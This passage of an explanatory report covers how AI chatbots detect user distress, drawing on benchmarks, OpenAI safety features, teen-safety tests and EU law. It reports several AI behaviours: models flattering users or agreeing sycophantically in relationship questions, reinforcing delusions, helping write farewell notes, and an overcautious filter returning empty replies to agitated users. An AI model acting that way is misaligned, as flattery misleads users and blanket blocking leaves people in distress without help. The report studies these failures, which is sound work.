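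Together with new training, this increased safe replies in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively, on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. It also used its own tests, which consisted of deliberately hard cases.

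The model improved when it had the earlier messages and training in using them, so at least part of its apparent failure to read people was a failure to track context. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here, because a false note that somebody had been suicidal could distort later chats.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT first tells the user that this may happen, and trained reviewers check the case before an alert goes out. The alert does not include any of the chat. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version with stronger protections for users who say they are under 18 or whom the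 system estimates to be.

### Missing distress that nobody states

Models now handle overt crises fairly well. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

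Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by Mpathic, a company whose 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. This fits the drop in performance from apparent to hidden emotion in FACET. Models also had lower emotion scores in AttuneBench for users with a diagnosis, which suggests that the people most at risk may be the hardest to read.

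*K-Bench* (2026), published four months later, is more encouraging. It uses simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns and concludes that current models can do remarkably well when risk emerges over a sustained conversation. The difference from Mpathic's result may be due to newer models, or simulated patients may reveal more by turn 20 than many real people ever would.

The most critical test of ChatGPT itself is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Parents are supposed to receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but over a dozen new accounts that explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating triggered none.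 Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered alerts.

OpenAI disputes the tests. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports the company's position that a new link between parent and teenager can take hours to activate, so most tests probably ended too early. Common Sense Media answers that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still got no timely alert. Activation time could explain missing alerts on the other accounts, but not missing referrals, which ChatGPT makes in its own reply. The testers stated the danger openly in the alert tests, and a system can recognise a crisis without acting on it, so those failures are weak evidence about how well ChatGPT reads distress.

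### Treating frustration as danger

In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching some users to a different model mid-chat when they touched on emotional topics. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone venting about a bad day could therefore have the model change without warning.

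An automatic filter can leave a user in distress with no reply at all. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. One model, which the paper doesn't name when reporting this result, returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. The filter apparently reacted more to heated language than to danger. The pattern suggests it might also block replies to users who are merely annoyed, but the benchmark can't show how often, because every user in it was in distress.

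False alarms also take up human attention. In the earlier example, reviewers would have to read 10,000 false alarms to find 1,350 people at risk. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

OpenAI checked whether its safety summaries made ordinary chats worse and found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without them. But most ordinary chats contain nothing that a detector would confuse with danger, so the average would barely change even if the few frustrated users had a much worse experience. A better test would include only angry or exasperated users who are not at risk. This is worth testing because FACET found that most models overrate suicide risk when the signs conflict.

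### Offering solutions to someone who wants to be heard

Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will still help with creative writing when details suggest the story is about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes.

Everyday misreadings are milder. In FACET, for example, GPT-5 answered a hurt wife with communication frameworks. There is good evidence that people dislike such replies, but little on how much harm they do.

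The opposite mistake, agreeing with someone who may only want to be heard, is easier to count. Anthropic used an automatic grader to look for sycophancy in requests for guidance and found it in 9% of conversations overall but 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic attributes the difference to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made the same kind of error.

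Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that included this kind of pressure. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, although the two models also differed in other ways.

People in crisis need more than a model that listens. Rein and colleagues found that several models passed more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the clinicians' recommended steps towards help 35.3% of the time. Most of these replies still offered some route to a human, though 5.5% of conversations in a sample offered none. The scoring favours longer replies, so it may overstate the shortfall for brief ones. Even so, "stop offering solutions" would clearly be bad advice for these conversations,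 and the model has to work out whether it is in one.

### Acting on a wrong guess about the person

Nobody seems to have measured what happens when a deployed assistant adapts to a mistaken idea of a user's personality. The closest evidence concerns age. ChatGPT uses signals such as activity times and conversation topics to estimate whether a user is a minor. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never switched any of them to the teen version, even after the tester said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

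A user can state their age in one sentence, yet the wrong classification persisted even after that. A label such as "anxious" or "disagreeable" would be harder to correct because users may not know it exists, and behaviour that contradicts it can always be dismissed as a good day. An assistant that had wrongly classified the user with the cover letter as fragile might keep softening its criticism, and the user might then send the letter with its faults uncorrected.

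A model can also refuse to guess. Anthropic describes a user who wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked the model to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Claude Mythos Preview declined, explaining that it didn't have enough information.

### The case against better perception

A model that reads people better is the obvious remedy for all four problems, but a company could also use that ability to take advantage of users. An assistant that can tell that the user with the cover letter is anxious could reassure them, or it could offer them a paid editing service when they are least able to say no. Anthropic cites research by the UK AI Security Institute showing that people are very likely to adopt an AI's guidance even when the stakes are high, and OpenAI's figures suggest that over a million people a week may be strongly attached to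 ChatGPT. A company that wanted more of these users' time would benefit from knowing when they are lonely.

The balance of benefits is particularly bad for reading personality, because modest gains in accuracy help advertisers and others who target large groups before they help the individual user. Reading emotion is different, because noticing that someone is in danger tonight can help that person directly, and the information soon loses its value to anyone else.

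One answer is to limit what the system may do with its inferences. OpenAI says that its safety summaries expire and are not for personalisation, which separates protective use from commercial use. But this separation is a company policy that outsiders can't easily check and that OpenAI could change. Refusing to make models better at reading users would not remove the risk either, since current models already infer a good deal about people from text, and it would not help users who don't state their distress.

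### What European law covers

The EU AI Act's special rules for emotion recognition mostly do not apply to typed chats. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face. The words of a message are not biometric data, so an assistant that infers from them that a user is desperate falls outside the definition. This means that the Act's high-risk category for emotion recognition does not cover it, and neither does the duty to tell people that such a system is analysing them.

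The Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools is less clear, because its wording doesn't mention biometric data. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which excludes analyzing written text but includes inferring emotion from the way someone types. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could interpret the ban more broadly.

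The ban could cover a system that detects despair in an employee's voice, but it would not cover one that detects despair in the same words typed into a chat, even though the text system may be more accurate when people say plainly how they feel.

Other rules still apply to typed chats. The AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A mental illness might count as a disability, but the list doesn't include ordinary grief or loneliness. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers profiling from any personal data, including text, and sets stricter conditions for health data. These laws restrict how a company uses an inference about a user's feelings more than they restrict making the inference.

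### Asking the user

An assistant can often avoid guessing by asking. It could ask the user with the cover letter, "Shall I just cut it to a page, or do you want to talk about what sounds wrong?" The question takes a few seconds, and the user decides how much to reveal. Asking makes sense because AttuneBench found that models, like the human raters, often misjudge what a person wants from a reply. Each reply in OpenAI's published examples also ends with a question about how the user sees the situation.

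People who hide their distress may also hide it when asked, and an assistant that asks everyone about their feelings would soon annoy the many users who only want a shorter letter. The assistant still needs to recognize when a question is worthwhile, but this is easier than naming the emotion correctly. A mistaken question is also easier to repair than a mistaken inference, because the user can just say no.

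In an emergency, the assistant can't rely on the user's answer alone. Someone who has described a plan to kill themselves and then says they are fine still needs a way to get help. The user's answer is enough for deciding tone, level of detail, and whether to comfort or advise, and the user can change it the next day.
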